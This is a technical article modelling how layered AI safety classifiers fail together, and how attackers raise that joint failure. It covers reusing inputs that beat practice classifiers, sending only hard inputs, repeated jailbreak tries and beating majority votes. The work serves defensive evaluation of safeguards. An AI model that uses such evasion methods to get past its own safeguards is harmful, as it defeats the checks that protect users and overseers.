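# Adversarially Chosen Inputs and Coincident Failure in Layered AI Safeguards

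## What do coincident failure, difficulty and usage profile mean?

Companies that run large AI models protect them with safeguards. Here, a safeguard is a single component meant to stop harmful inputs or outputs. It may be a classifier (a smaller model trained to tell harmful text from harmless), a list of forbidden patterns, or a second large model that checks what the first is about to do. Many developers layer several safeguards, which security engineers call defense in depth. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes classifiers that watch for dangerous biology requests to Claude Fable 5 and send them to a less capable model. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, add another detector to Anthropic's defenses by having Claude give a short safety assessment of each conversation right after responding. Much of the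 theory of how much protection layering adds comes from software reliability, where engineers of aircraft and nuclear plants wanted to know how much safer two separately written programs are than one.

A company might train two harm classifiers, each on data labeled by a different team of annotators, with the teams working independently. Every request passes through both classifiers, and either one can block it. This arrangement is called a veto stack. A demand is a harmful input that the safeguards ought to stop, and a miss is a safeguard's failure to stop one. A coincident failure occurs when all the safeguards miss the same demand, which is the only way a harmful input gets through a veto stack.

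If two classifiers each miss 1 demand in 1,000 and fail independently, both should miss 1 in a million (1/1,000 × 1/1,000). *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the general form: if the layers fail independently, an attack succeeds with a probability equal to the product of the layers' miss rates. The result depends on that independence, which people seldom check. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) found that the literature on securing language models recommends stacking defenses on the grounds that their mistakes are probably uncorrelated, a claim based on how different the mechanisms look.

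Multiplying the two classifiers' failure probabilities is correct only if the second classifier does as well on the demands the first one missed as it does on demands in general. There is good reason to expect it to do worse on the missed demands.

### The Eckhardt–Lee model

In the NASA memorandum *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) studied systems in which several teams each write a program to the same specification and a voter takes the majority answer. Designers of such systems hoped that the teams would make different mistakes.

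The model starts with the set of all inputs the software could receive. For a finished program, the score function v(x) equals 1 if the program gives a wrong output on input x and 0 otherwise. Inputs arrive at random according to a probability distribution Q, called the usage profile. The program's failure probability is the total probability, under Q, of the inputs for which v(x) = 1.

Eckhardt and Lee treat the program itself as random. They regard it as one draw from all the programs that the programmers who might have taken the job would have written. Let θ(x) be the proportion of those programs that fail on input x. If θ(x) = 0.3, three in ten of them get x wrong. Eckhardt and Lee named θ the intensity of coincident errors. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, call it the difficulty function, which is the better name for present purposes. Difficulty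 depends on both the input and the development process, so different tools or programmers would give the same input a different θ.

Two teams that work apart amount to two independent draws from the population. Fix an input x. The first program fails on it with probability θ(x), the second fails with probability θ(x), and since the draws are independent both fail with probability θ(x)². So far there is no dependence at all. But nobody knows in advance which input will arrive, so the probability of a joint failure is the average of θ(x)² over the profile:

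P(both miss) = E[θ²]

The variance of any quantity is the mean of its square minus the square of its mean. Rearranged for θ, that gives

P(both miss) = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the square of the single-program failure probability, which is the estimate you get by assuming independence. The second term, a variance, is the amount by which that estimate is too low. It is never negative, and it is zero only when θ is the same for every input that has a nonzero probability under Q. So separately developed programs fail independently, on average over the draws, if and only if all those inputs are equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee thought this unlikely in most applications, and it is hard to imagine a harm classifier for which it would hold.

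They used a coin example to show how two unconnected things can be correlated. Two similar coins each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. Someone picks the condition at random, with equal chances, and tosses both coins. Overall, each coin lands tails half the time, so multiplying their probabilities gives 0.25 for both landing tails. The actual probability is 0.5 × 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.26. The 0.01 difference is the variance of the tails probability across the two conditions. It arises because the coins share the same condition, even though neither influences the other.

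The same fact reads more intuitively the other way round. Seeing one program fail is evidence that the input was a hard one, which is bad news about the second program. Littlewood and colleagues put the chance that the second fails, given that the first has, at

P(second misses | first misses) = E[θ] + Var(θ)/E[θ]

Their worked example has five possible demands and four possible programs. One demand makes up 99% of arrivals, and none of the programs fail on it. Two others, together 0.85% of arrivals, have difficulties of 0.6 and 0.7, and the remaining two are rarer and easier. A randomly chosen program fails with probability 0.0058. Squaring that gives about 0.000034, but the probability that two programs both fail is 0.0037, about 110 times higher. When the first program fails, the second also fails 64% of the time.

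### How large the error can be

Those five demands include some that most programs get wrong. Eckhardt and Lee's numerical example is more striking because no input in it causes more than 10% of the possible programs to fail. They supposed that about 98.98% of inputs have difficulty θ = 0 and that the rest have difficulties between 0.01 and 0.10, with higher values progressively rarer. The average failure probability is about 2 × 10⁻⁴.

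If versions fail independently, five are enough for majority voting to bring the system's failure probability below 10⁻⁹. When difficulty varies as Eckhardt and Lee assumed, it takes seventeen. Five versions then reduce the failure probability by roughly a factor of a hundred compared with a single version, but with independent failures the reduction would be more than a factor of 100,000. Eckhardt and Lee had no measured values of θ, so they chose a distribution they found reasonable. Their result illustrates how much effect modest variation in difficulty can have, but it does not predict how many versions a particular system would need.

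Unlike a majority vote, a veto stack fails only when every version in it fails. Under the same distribution, two versions drawn from that population both fail with probability 6.0 × 10⁻⁶, about 145 times the probability if their failures were independent.

Versions can fail together far more often than independence predicts even when every θ is small, and Eckhardt and Lee warn specifically against reading a low intensity as independence. In another of their hypothetical populations, θ is 0.05 for 1 input in 100,000 and 0 for all the others. A single version fails with probability only 5 × 10⁻⁷. Two versions in a veto arrangement both fail with probability 2.5 × 10⁻⁸, which is 100,000 times the independent prediction because the failures are concentrated on so few inputs.

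The two classifiers from the opening example could come from any of several populations, all with the same miss rate of 1 in 1,000. For simplicity, let a fraction of demands be equally hard and the rest have θ = 0.

| Share of demands that are hard | θ on those demands | One classifier misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
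| 0.2% | 0.5 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

Only the top row gives 1 in a million. In the bottom row, the second classifier adds nothing because every classifier the process could produce misses the same demands. A company that tests its classifiers one at a time learns only the value in the third column, so it cannot tell which row it is in.

Adding classifiers does not solve the problem in the bottom row either. With n safeguards drawn the same way, the chance that all of them miss is E[θⁿ], which falls as n grows but never below the share of demands on which θ = 1. Under majority voting, adding voters makes a wrong majority more likely where θ exceeds one half, whereas an extra safeguard with a veto can never raise the miss rate, though it does add false alarms.

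### From programs to safeguards

For AI, a program corresponds to a safeguard, and the specification corresponds to the written policy on what counts as harm. The population of programs corresponds to the set of classifiers that could have resulted if other annotators had labeled the data or if training had gone slightly differently. θ(x) is the probability that a safeguard drawn at random from that set misses the input x.

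When two teams label their data separately, one team's accidental errors, such as a misread instruction or a mislabeled batch of examples, do not carry over to the other team's data. In the model's terms, separate labeling makes the draws independent. But Eckhardt and Lee note that independence in this sense "refers only to the selection process", so it does not imply that the misses are independent. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* (Popov and Littlewood, 2004) makes the same point about software versions. The versions are statistically independent and fail independently on any fixed demand, but on a random demand they fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

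Even assuming independent draws is optimistic. Littlewood and colleagues note that teams kept apart can communicate indirectly, for example when one team finds a fault in the common specification and managers send the correction to everybody. Labeling teams that work from one policy document can influence each other in the same way. The model is pessimistic in another respect, because it gives both safeguards the same difficulty function. A later extension by Littlewood and Miller allows each safeguard to have its own.

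Disguised intent is one thing that might make an input hard for every team's classifier. Some legitimate biology looks dangerous. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug whose developers isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Because legitimate research can look like this, a dangerous task can pass for legitimate research, and the request may not contain the information needed to tell them apart. A second team of annotators would lack the same information, because they read the same request.

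Rare subject matter is another source of difficulty. *Poly-Guard* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guard models from Meta, Google, Microsoft and others on material from eight domains. Thirteen of the 19 missed more than half of the unsafe examples on legal content, while only 6 did on cybersecurity. Those models are no longer current, and some of their makers may never have meant them to cover legal misconduct. The counts are by domain, so they show that separately built safeguards are weak in the same areas, but not how often two of them miss the same item.

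Unclear policy can also cause coincident failure. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* that a ban on "offensive language" leaves open whether quoting such language for teaching breaks the rule. Suppose such a case should be blocked, but half of all possible teams would read the rule leniently and train a classifier that lets it through. Then θ is about 0.5, and two separately labeled classifiers both miss it about a quarter of the time. A single classifier would miss it half the time, so separate labeling helps, but far less than a miss rate averaged over easy and hard cases would suggest.

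All of this also applies outside safeguards. The textbook chapter *Planning for Mistakes* warns against treating the errors of machine-learned models as random noise just because people report accuracy as a percentage. Its example is a train's obstacle detector that works in almost all cases but has difficulty recognizing wheelchair users.

### Average pairs and actual pairs

The Eckhardt–Lee result concerns averages over all the programs a development process might have produced. A company's two particular classifiers may fail together more or less often than the average pair. Eckhardt and Lee allow for the possibility that two specific programs never fail on the same input, so finding such a pair would not refute the theorem.

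For a particular pair there is a separate identity, which Alotaibi and Ahmed apply to safeguards. If the two miss rates on the same demands are p₁ and p₂, then

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where φ (phi) is the correlation between the two yes-or-no outcomes "the first misses" and "the second misses". Multiplying the miss rates is the special case φ = 0. When misses are rare, a small φ does a lot of damage. With both rates at 1 in 1,000, a correlation of 0.1, which most people would call weak, raises the joint miss rate from 1 in a million to about 1 in 10,000.

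φ can't be computed from the two miss rates, and θ(x) is even harder to obtain, because estimating it for a single input would require testing many separately developed safeguards on that input. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that one can't infer a system failure probability of 10⁻⁶ from two versions that each fail with probability 10⁻³, and that someone has to measure the pair. The model doesn't give the probability that both fail together, but it explains why independence is a poor default assumption, which John Knight and Nancy Leveson's 1980s experiment confirmed for ordinary software.

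### Three kinds of traffic

Everything above depends on Q, the usage profile, and a deployed AI model receives three very different kinds of request.

Most requests are harmless, and the only possible error on a harmless request is a false alarm, because there is nothing to miss. When Anthropic retrained its biology classifier in August 2026, the number of biology requests diverted to the weaker model fell by about 85% in the company's testing. That figure measures the benefit to legitimate users, and Anthropic checked separately whether the new classifier still catches harmful requests. Adding layers also tends to reduce misses but increase false alarms. Yang (2026) notes in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* that, for safeguards on the actions of AI agents, a stack misses only if every layer misses, while any single layer can raise a false alarm.

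The miss rate has to exclude harmless requests. If 1 request in 10,000 is harmful and a safeguard misses half of the harmful ones, its misses make up only 1 in 20,000 of all requests. Counting all requests would make the safeguard look highly reliable, even though it fails half the time it is needed. So for safeguards, Q is a distribution over demands only.

The ordinary profile is the distribution of harmful requests from people who make no effort to get around the safeguards. Hard demands occur in it as often as disguised-looking, unusual or ambiguous requests happen to come up. Misses on this profile are difficult to measure because someone first has to establish which requests were harmful. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful. This comparison is sensible, but it leaves out harmful conversations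 that both detectors miss, which are the coincident failures. Zhang and colleagues also report that the new layer exposed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified, which is direct evidence that it does not merely repeat their misses.

The remaining requests come from people who select inputs because the inputs are likely to get through. These people include attackers and red teams, the testers whom developers engage to find a system's weaknesses by attacking it. They may reword a request, try again, and keep what works. The resulting distribution is the adversarial profile, written Q′. Anthropic treats resistance to jailbreaks (attempts to bypass a safeguard) as a separate requirement, alongside avoiding false alarms and misses.

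E[θ] and Var(θ) are both averages over the usage profile Q, so both change when Q changes, even if the safeguards, and therefore θ(x) for every x, stay the same. Popov and Littlewood remark that the usage distribution may vary between user environments, and Littlewood and colleagues insist that a software product's reliability always means its reliability in a particular environment. Yang's measurements show how much a single safeguard's miss rate can vary with no attacker present. A layer of 174 pattern-matching rules missed 6.1% of the actions it should have blocked in one collection of test cases and 52.9% in another. Part of that gap arose because the developers had patched the rules using cases from the first collection, while the second covered a domain the rules did not target.

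Suppose the two coins stay the same, but the condition with the 0.6 chance of tails comes up nine times in ten instead of five. Each coin now lands tails with probability 0.58, and both do with probability 0.34, up from 0.26. They land tails together more often because the harder condition comes up more often, even though the variance has dropped from 0.01 to 0.0036 and the coins are therefore closer to independent.

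## How much does choosing hard inputs raise the chance that every safeguard fails?

Attackers can change which inputs reach a pair of safeguards without changing θ(x), just as the shift in conditions did with the two coins. How much this raises the chance that both safeguards fail depends on how well the attackers can pick out the hard inputs. A small numerical example lets us compare the cases.

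Suppose demands come in three kinds.

| Kind of demand | Share of the ordinary profile | θ |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.98 | 0.001 |
| Medium | 0.019 | 0.05 |
| Hard | 0.001 | 0.6 |

These values are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real safeguard. But sorting demands into types is an established practice. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues did it for a nuclear reactor's protection system in *The impact of 'difficulty' variation on the probability of coincident failure* (2004). They needed fewer than twenty types and could estimate how often the hardware would fail on each.

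On the ordinary profile, a safeguard picked at random misses a demand with probability

0.98 × 0.001 + 0.019 × 0.05 + 0.001 × 0.6 = 0.00253

which is about 1 in 400. Two safeguards both miss with probability

0.98 × 0.001² + 0.019 × 0.05² + 0.001 × 0.6² = 0.00041

or about 1 in 2,400. Squaring the single miss rate gives 0.0000064, so the two fail together 64 times as often as independence predicts. Very little of the traffic is responsible for this. Hard inputs are one demand in a thousand and account for 88% of the joint misses. Easy inputs produce 39% of a single safeguard's misses but only about 0.2% of the joint ones.

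### Reweighting the profile

The density ratio w(x) is Q′(x)/Q(x), the number of times likelier an input is under the adversarial profile than under the ordinary one. To average anything over the adversarial profile, multiply it by w and average over the ordinary profile. The joint miss rate under attack is therefore

P(both miss under Q′) = E[wθ²]

where E still means an average over ordinary demands. Since w averages to 1, this is the same as

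E[wθ²] = E[θ²] + Cov(w, θ²)

The covariance is positive when the attacker tends to favor inputs with high θ², and in that case joint failure goes up.

If w never falls as θ rises, meaning that harder inputs gain at least as much weight as easier ones, then joint failure cannot fall. For two demands x and y drawn independently from the ordinary profile, the product (w(x) − w(y))(θ²(x) − θ²(y)) is never negative, because the harder demand has a w at least as large. The average of this product is twice the covariance of w and θ², so the covariance cannot be negative either. Joint failure stays the same only if all demands are equally hard or the attacker's choices are unrelated to difficulty.

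A similar argument that weights demands by θ from the start gives a stronger result. This kind of selection raises the joint miss rate by at least as large a factor as the single miss rate. For example, if attackers make one safeguard miss ten times as often, both safeguards will miss together at least ten times as often.

Without the condition on w, choosing inputs that a single safeguard is more likely to miss can make it less likely that two safeguards both fail. Suppose a red team finds many medium inputs but never a hard one, so that its attacks are 90% easy and 10% medium. A single safeguard misses 0.0059 of them, more than twice its ordinary rate. Two safeguards both miss 0.00025 of them, which is less than their ordinary rate of 0.00041. The red team would not discover that its attacks are an easier test of the pair by testing safeguards one at a time.

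The formula also doesn't cover inputs that an attacker may send but ordinary users never do, such as text in a format nobody would normally type. Q(x) is zero for those inputs, so they have no density ratio, and no amount of ordinary traffic can reveal θ on them. The joint miss rate on these inputs has to be estimated separately.

Reliability engineers have long worried about changing profiles, mostly without an attacker in mind. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) gives a worked example in which one rare class of demand grows from 0.2% to 10.2% of the total. The density ratio for that class is 51, and the approximate upper bound on the failure probability rises by the same factor.

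### Reusing inputs that beat other safeguards

Attackers can't look up θ(x), but they can collect evidence about it. Suppose they have access to k safeguards similar to the deployed ones, such as an older version of the product or another company's classifier. They try ordinary harmful requests on all k safeguards and keep those that all of them miss.

If the k safeguards are independent draws from the population, an input x survives this filter with probability θ(x)ᵏ. The survivors therefore have the density ratio w = θᵏ/E[θᵏ], which rises with θ, so the result above applies. On these survivors,

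P(a fresh safeguard misses) = E[θᵏ⁺¹] / E[θᵏ]

P(two fresh safeguards both miss) = E[θᵏ⁺²] / E[θᵏ]

"Fresh" means another independent draw that played no part in the filtering.

With a filter of one safeguard (k = 1), hard inputs go from 0.1% of the mix to 24%, and easy and medium inputs share the rest almost equally. A fresh safeguard then misses 16% of the time, compared with 0.25% on ordinary demands. Two fresh safeguards both miss 8.6% of the time, which is 211 times their ordinary rate. With a filter of two safeguards, hard inputs make up 88% of the survivors, a fresh safeguard misses 53% of the time, and two fresh safeguards both miss 32% of the time.

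*Extensions to Models of Coincident Failure in Multiversion Software* (Salako, 2012) derives the k = 1 formula for one fresh safeguard as the chance that one version in a two-version system fails given that the other already has, with no attacker involved. The same formula therefore describes both a backup that fails just when it is needed and an attack that carries over from one safeguard to another. In the example, a pair of safeguards fails together 64 times as often as independence predicts, and therefore an input that has beaten one safeguard is also 64 times more likely than an ordinary demand to beat the next.

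Filtering takes extra effort. Someone who sends ordinary harmful requests straight to the deployed pair needs an average of about 2,450 for one success. Someone who filters through one practice safeguard tries about 395 requests to find each survivor and needs about 12 survivors to beat the pair. That comes to some 4,600 requests, nearly twice as many, but only about 12 of them reach the deployed system. A developer who relies on noticing repeated attempts and closing the account would have far fewer attempts to notice.

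Real attackers do better than trying requests blindly, so the totals don't estimate actual effort. The finding about how effort divides between private and visible work is more robust.

### Repeated tries against the same pair

An attacker with no practice safeguard can simply keep going at the deployed ones. Let q be the probability that a particular pair both miss an input drawn from whatever the attacker is trying. If the tries are independent draws, at least one of n gets through with probability

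1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If a pair of safeguards has a joint miss rate equal to the ordinary average, q = 0.00041, a thousand tries have a 34% chance of at least one success. If the two safeguards' misses were independent, q would be 0.0000064 and the chance would be 0.6%.

Before the first success, the attacker sends an ordinary mix of demands, and the pair of safeguards performs exactly as well per demand as it does for everyone else. The attacker selects for hard inputs only afterwards, by keeping the one input that worked and discarding the other 999.

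An attacker can also combine persistence with filtering. For inputs that have already beaten one practice safeguard, q is 0.086, so the probability that at least one of five tries succeeds is 0.36. This is slightly higher than the probability for a thousand unfiltered tries.

The formula applies to an attacker who would accept any harmful request getting through, but not to one who keeps rewording a particular request. If each rewording stays in the original request's class, and the pair of safeguards jointly misses a share θ² of the inputs in each class, then after a thousand tries an easy request has got through with probability 0.1%, a medium one with probability 92%, and a hard one almost certainly. Weighted by the classes' ordinary shares, the attacker with a particular request succeeds 1.9% of the time, compared with 34% for the attacker who would accept any request, even though both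 start with the same joint miss rate of 0.00041 per try.

Jailbreak experiments show this split between single requests and averages. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, reanalyzed repeated attacks on versions of Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3, using 159 harmful requests from a standard test set. For any one request, the chance that every attempt had failed shrank exponentially with the number of attempts, as in the formula. Averaged over requests, this chance generally fell much more slowly, roughly as a power of the number of attempts, because a small group of requests had very low success probabilities. One Llama 3 model was an exception because every request eventually succeeded against it, leaving no such group.

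Forecasts therefore depend on how many requests are nearly impossible. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, to describe how the probability of success varies across requests. Using 100 tries per request, they forecast the success rate after 1,000 tries with 86% less error than a simpler method. They also found that ranking attacks by a single try can be misleading. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack method did worse than another on the first try but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

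*Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes the clean power law and instead fits a log-normal distribution, which has fewer nearly impossible requests. The two curves can agree closely over a hundred tries and diverge over a hundred thousand, so a long extrapolation depends largely on which one the analyst picks. Feng and colleagues add that their fitted values may change with a different set of requests. These experiments attacked whole systems, some of them now old, and did not isolate cases where individual safeguards failed together, though the arithmetic of repeated tries is the same for both.

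Rewording can also move a request from one class to another, which the calculation above ruled out. A single try at an easy request has a 1 in a million chance of getting past both safeguards. A disguise that turns the request into a hard one raises that chance to 36%. It would take about 450,000 tries at the easy version to reach the same chance.

### Sending only hard inputs

In the most extreme case, the attacker has learned what hard inputs look like and sends only those. In the example, w is then 1,000 for hard inputs and 0 for the rest. One safeguard misses 60% of these attacks, and two safeguards both miss 36%, about 880 times their ordinary joint miss rate. The factor is less than 1,000 because only 88% of the ordinary joint misses come from hard inputs.

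Adding a second safeguard cuts misses by a factor of about 6 on ordinary demands, but only by a factor of 1.7 on hard inputs. A developer who wants the whole stack to miss fewer than 1 demand in 1,000 needs two safeguards for ordinary demands and fourteen against an attacker who chooses hard inputs.

Attackers can matter even when they are a small share of the traffic. Suppose 1% of demands come from people who send only hard inputs and the other 99% follow the ordinary profile. The joint miss rate over all demands rises to 0.0040, nearly ten times the rate without attackers, and the attackers account for nine in ten of the joint misses.

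### One known pair

The 36% is an average over possible pairs, but a deployed product has only one pair, and its outcome on any given input is usually fixed in advance. Salako bases the software models on the assumption that a version always fails or always succeeds on a given demand, provided that the demand's description includes everything that affects the result, such as the program's internal state. For a safeguard, that would include the earlier conversation.

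Each safeguard misses a fixed set of inputs. If the two safeguards' sets don't overlap, the veto stack has a joint miss rate of zero, whatever anyone sends. If they do overlap, however slightly, an attacker who finds one shared miss can send it repeatedly, and the joint miss rate on that attacker's traffic is 1. A developer can't tell from an average such as E[wθ²] whether the sets overlap.

In *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, Littlewood and Strigini (2004) therefore separate new intrusions from repeated ones. After intruders discover a hole, they may exploit it intensively until someone fixes it, so the pattern of intrusions changes at the first success. Littlewood and Strigini suggest the time until that first success as a simple measure of security. In the running example, the first success takes about 2,450 ordinary tries against a pair of safeguards with the average joint miss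 rate. After that, the number of successes depends much more on how fast the developer notices and repairs the hole than on the miss rate.

Some safeguards, such as a large model asked to judge a request, can give different answers when shown the same text twice. An input that gets past two safeguards once may therefore be caught when it is repeated, but one that gets past both half the time is still very useful to an attacker.

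### Why correlation is a poor gauge of danger

A natural way to monitor a stack is to track φ, the correlation between the two safeguards' misses, and treat a low value as a sign that they fail for different reasons. For two safeguards drawn at random from the population, φ = Var(θ)/(E[θ](1 − E[θ])), with the variance and mean taken over the current profile. The table shows how φ changes as selection gets stronger.

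| Inputs sent | Share that are hard | One misses | Both miss | Compared with ordinary joint rate | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary demands | 0.1% | 0.0025 | 0.00041 | 1 | 0.159 |
| Beat one earlier safeguard | 24% | 0.161 | 0.086 | 211 times | 0.445 |
| Beat two | 88% | 0.535 | 0.318 | 777 times | 0.128 |
| Beat three | 99% | 0.594 | 0.356 | 872 times | 0.014 |
| Hard inputs only | 100% | 0.600 | 0.360 | 881 times | 0 |

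The two safeguards fail together more often at each step as the inputs get harder, but the correlation between their failures (φ) nearly triples and then falls to about zero. On inputs that beat two earlier safeguards, the pair fails together 777 times as often as on ordinary traffic, even though φ is lower.

This is because φ depends on how much the inputs vary in difficulty. One safeguard's miss helps predict the other's only when the input's difficulty is uncertain. Inputs filtered through one safeguard are still a good mix of easy, medium and hard, so a miss is quite informative. When every input is hard, a miss adds no information about difficulty, so the misses are exactly independent on average. The multiplication rule, which failed badly on ordinary traffic, then gives the right answer, 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

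A red team could therefore correctly report that two safeguards missed its attacks independently of each other, even if more than a third of the attacks got past both. That independence would not be evidence of good layering. The ratio of actual joint failure to the rate expected under independence can mislead in the same way, because it falls from 64 on ordinary demands to 3.3 after one round of filtering and to 1 at the end, while joint failure becomes more likely.

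For a known pair of safeguards, φ is 1 when half the traffic is an input that both miss and half is an input that both catch. If all the traffic is the shared miss, which is the worst possible profile, φ is undefined because neither outcome varies and the formula divides zero by zero. Salako remarks that it would be extraordinary for two versions' failures to stay independent under every profile, and Eckhardt and Lee doubted in 1985 that one correlation coefficient could capture failures whose probability varies with the input. Anyone who reports φ for a pair of safeguards should also give the two miss rates and the profile, but the joint miss rate is more useful than any of these.

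### Majority votes and vetoes

A developer with three safeguards might require two of them to flag an input before blocking it. The attraction is fewer false alarms. If each safeguard wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests, independently of the others, a three-member veto stack blocks about 3% of harmless requests and a majority vote about 0.03%. (False alarms are unlikely to be independent either, for the same reason that misses aren't, so the true gap would be smaller.)

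A majority vote of three misses a demand when at least two members miss it, which has probability 3θ² − 2θ³. A veto stack of three misses the demand only when all three members do, which has probability θ³.

| Inputs sent | One safeguard misses | Majority of three misses | Three with vetoes miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary demands | 0.0025 | 0.00079 | 0.00022 |
| Beat one earlier safeguard | 0.161 | 0.156 | 0.051 |
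| Beat two | 0.535 | 0.572 | 0.190 |
| Hard inputs only | 0.600 | 0.648 | 0.216 |

On ordinary demands, the majority vote removes more than two-thirds of a single safeguard's misses. After one round of filtering, almost all of that benefit is gone. Against hard inputs, the vote is worse than a single safeguard, because the safeguards that miss an input tend to outvote those that catch it. Adding voters increases the misses further, and a majority of five misses 68% of hard inputs. The veto stack misses fewer inputs than the single safeguard in every row, because it misses an input only when every safeguard does.

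Eckhardt and Lee considered a hypothetical population in which 60% of programs fail on one small set of inputs and none fail on any others. Voting made that system less reliable than a single program. They thought this case "perhaps highly unlikely", which seems fair for accidental failures. But voting can reduce reliability whenever more than half of the programs fail on some inputs (θ above one half), and an attacker can make those inputs most of the traffic even if they are normally rare.

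Even without an attacker, adding voters can raise the miss rate. In the running example, a majority vote of five misses 0.00070 of ordinary demands, and a majority vote of seven misses slightly more, 0.00071. As the number of voters grows, the miss rate approaches 0.001, the share of demands on which most safeguards fail.

Littlewood and Strigini wrote that voting was comparatively rare in security at the time. The simplest arrangement they considered for intrusion detectors was to treat an alarm from any one detector as sufficient. They noted that each added detector increases coverage, but also false alarms and running costs. An attacker has to evade every detector in this arrangement, but can defeat a majority vote without evading them all.

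### Which features of the example matter

Since the numbers are invented, it is worth changing a few of them.

If hard inputs become ten times rarer in ordinary traffic and easy inputs replace them, the single miss rate falls from 0.0025 to 0.0020, and the joint rate falls to 0.000084, about a fifth of its former value. An attacker who sends only hard inputs still gets past both safeguards 36% of the time. That is now about 4,300 times the ordinary joint rate, up from 880 times, although the attacker succeeds no more often than before. Large multiples of this kind mostly measure how rare hard inputs were in the baseline. The joint failure rate under attack is more meaningful, and it depends on how high θ goes and on whether attackers can find the inputs where it is high.

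Next, suppose that better training data eliminates every miss on easy inputs. Each safeguard's ordinary miss rate drops by 39%, which would look like substantial progress in a safety report. But the ordinary joint miss rate drops by only 0.2%, and joint failure on hard inputs doesn't change. Halving θ on the hard inputs, from 0.6 to 0.3, lowers each safeguard's ordinary miss rate by only 12% but cuts joint failure under the strongest attack from 0.36 to 0.09.

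The example also treats all hard inputs as equally hard. Bishop and colleagues warn that such calculations are too optimistic when difficulty varies within a class. If half the hard inputs had θ = 0.3 and half had θ = 0.9, the average would still be 0.6, but two safeguards would both miss 45% of them. An attacker who could tell the halves apart could use only the harder half and get past both safeguards 81% of the time. Any class of demands coarse enough for a developer to measure probably contains some such variation, which an attacker can exploit by selecting further within the class.

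The assumption that both safeguards find the same inputs hard favors the attacker. If one safeguard missed the hard inputs with probability 0.6 and the other, built differently, missed them with probability 0.05, only 3% of those inputs would get past both.

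## Do safeguards with different weak points hold up when an attacker looks for the overlap?

Two safeguards built the same way tend to fail on the same inputs. A developer can try to avoid this by building them differently. For example, one might check the user's request and the other the model's answer. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the Eckhardt–Lee model to this case by giving each development method its own difficulty function. A method here means all the constraints on a team, such as a required programming language or testing routine.

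Let θA(x) be the probability that a safeguard built by method A misses input x, and θB(x) the same for method B. If the teams work apart, both safeguards miss x with probability θA(x)θB(x). Averaged over the usage profile, that gives

P(both miss) = E[θA]E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The first term is the estimate under independence. The second is a covariance, which replaces Eckhardt and Lee's variance and, unlike a variance, can be negative. It is negative when the inputs that one method handles badly tend to be those the other handles well, and in that case the two safeguards fail together less often than independent ones would. If the two methods are the same, the covariance equals the variance.

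*Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* (2023), which applies the model to neural networks, states that different difficulty functions will make failures negatively correlated. That is too strong, because two methods can differ in many ways and still both do badly on the same ambiguous cases. Littlewood and colleagues thought a positive covariance likely in practice and saw no way to justify assuming a negative one for a real system. They report that Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in Knight and Leveson's experimental data and a negative one in an experiment with deliberately planted errors, which they call "rather a contrived one". *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) found groups of programs that failed on the same inputs even though different AI agents had written them in different languages.

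Negative covariance also helps less when safeguards are already good. The joint miss rate can't fall below zero, so the covariance can't be lower than −E[θA]E[θB]. If two safeguards each miss 1 demand in 1,000, their joint miss rate is 1 in a million at zero covariance. Perfectly complementary weak points would lower it to zero, while fully shared ones would raise it to 1 in 1,000. Salako notes that among Knight and Leveson's 27 programs, the only negatively correlated pairs were those that never failed together. Negative covariance can help more when safeguards miss more often. Littlewood and Strigini expected intrusion detectors, which watch a network for signs of attack, to miss more often than tested software fails, because the detection methods have natural limits in addition to any bugs.

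### Separation, forced diversity and tailored diversity

Littlewood and Miller's model makes it worth asking what a developer has done to make two safeguards differ. Littlewood and Strigini distinguish three approaches.

Separation means isolating the components from common causes of failure, for instance by keeping the development teams apart. At best, this would normally make failures independent, which is unlikely under the Eckhardt–Lee model. Training safeguards on labels from separate teams is an example of separation. If both teams apply the same policy to similar material, and the developer trains the same kind of classifier on each set of labels, the safeguards share one difficulty function, so keeping the teams apart does nothing to make the covariance negative.

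Forced diversity means requiring components to differ, for example by making teams use different algorithms for the same task. Safeguards could use different model families, follow different written policies or judge from different evidence. Influences that the components can't avoid sharing may then affect them differently. In theory, they could fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent, or even never, but designers have no clear guide to how much they will gain.

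Designers who know in some detail what each component is bad at can choose components whose weaknesses don't coincide. This is called tailored diversity. Littlewood and Strigini give the hardware example of two subsystems that are each most reliable in a different temperature range. In security, tailoring means making each layer especially strong against the threats most likely to get through the others. Most of the security proposals that Littlewood and Strigini surveyed in 2004 used separation or forced diversity without tailoring.

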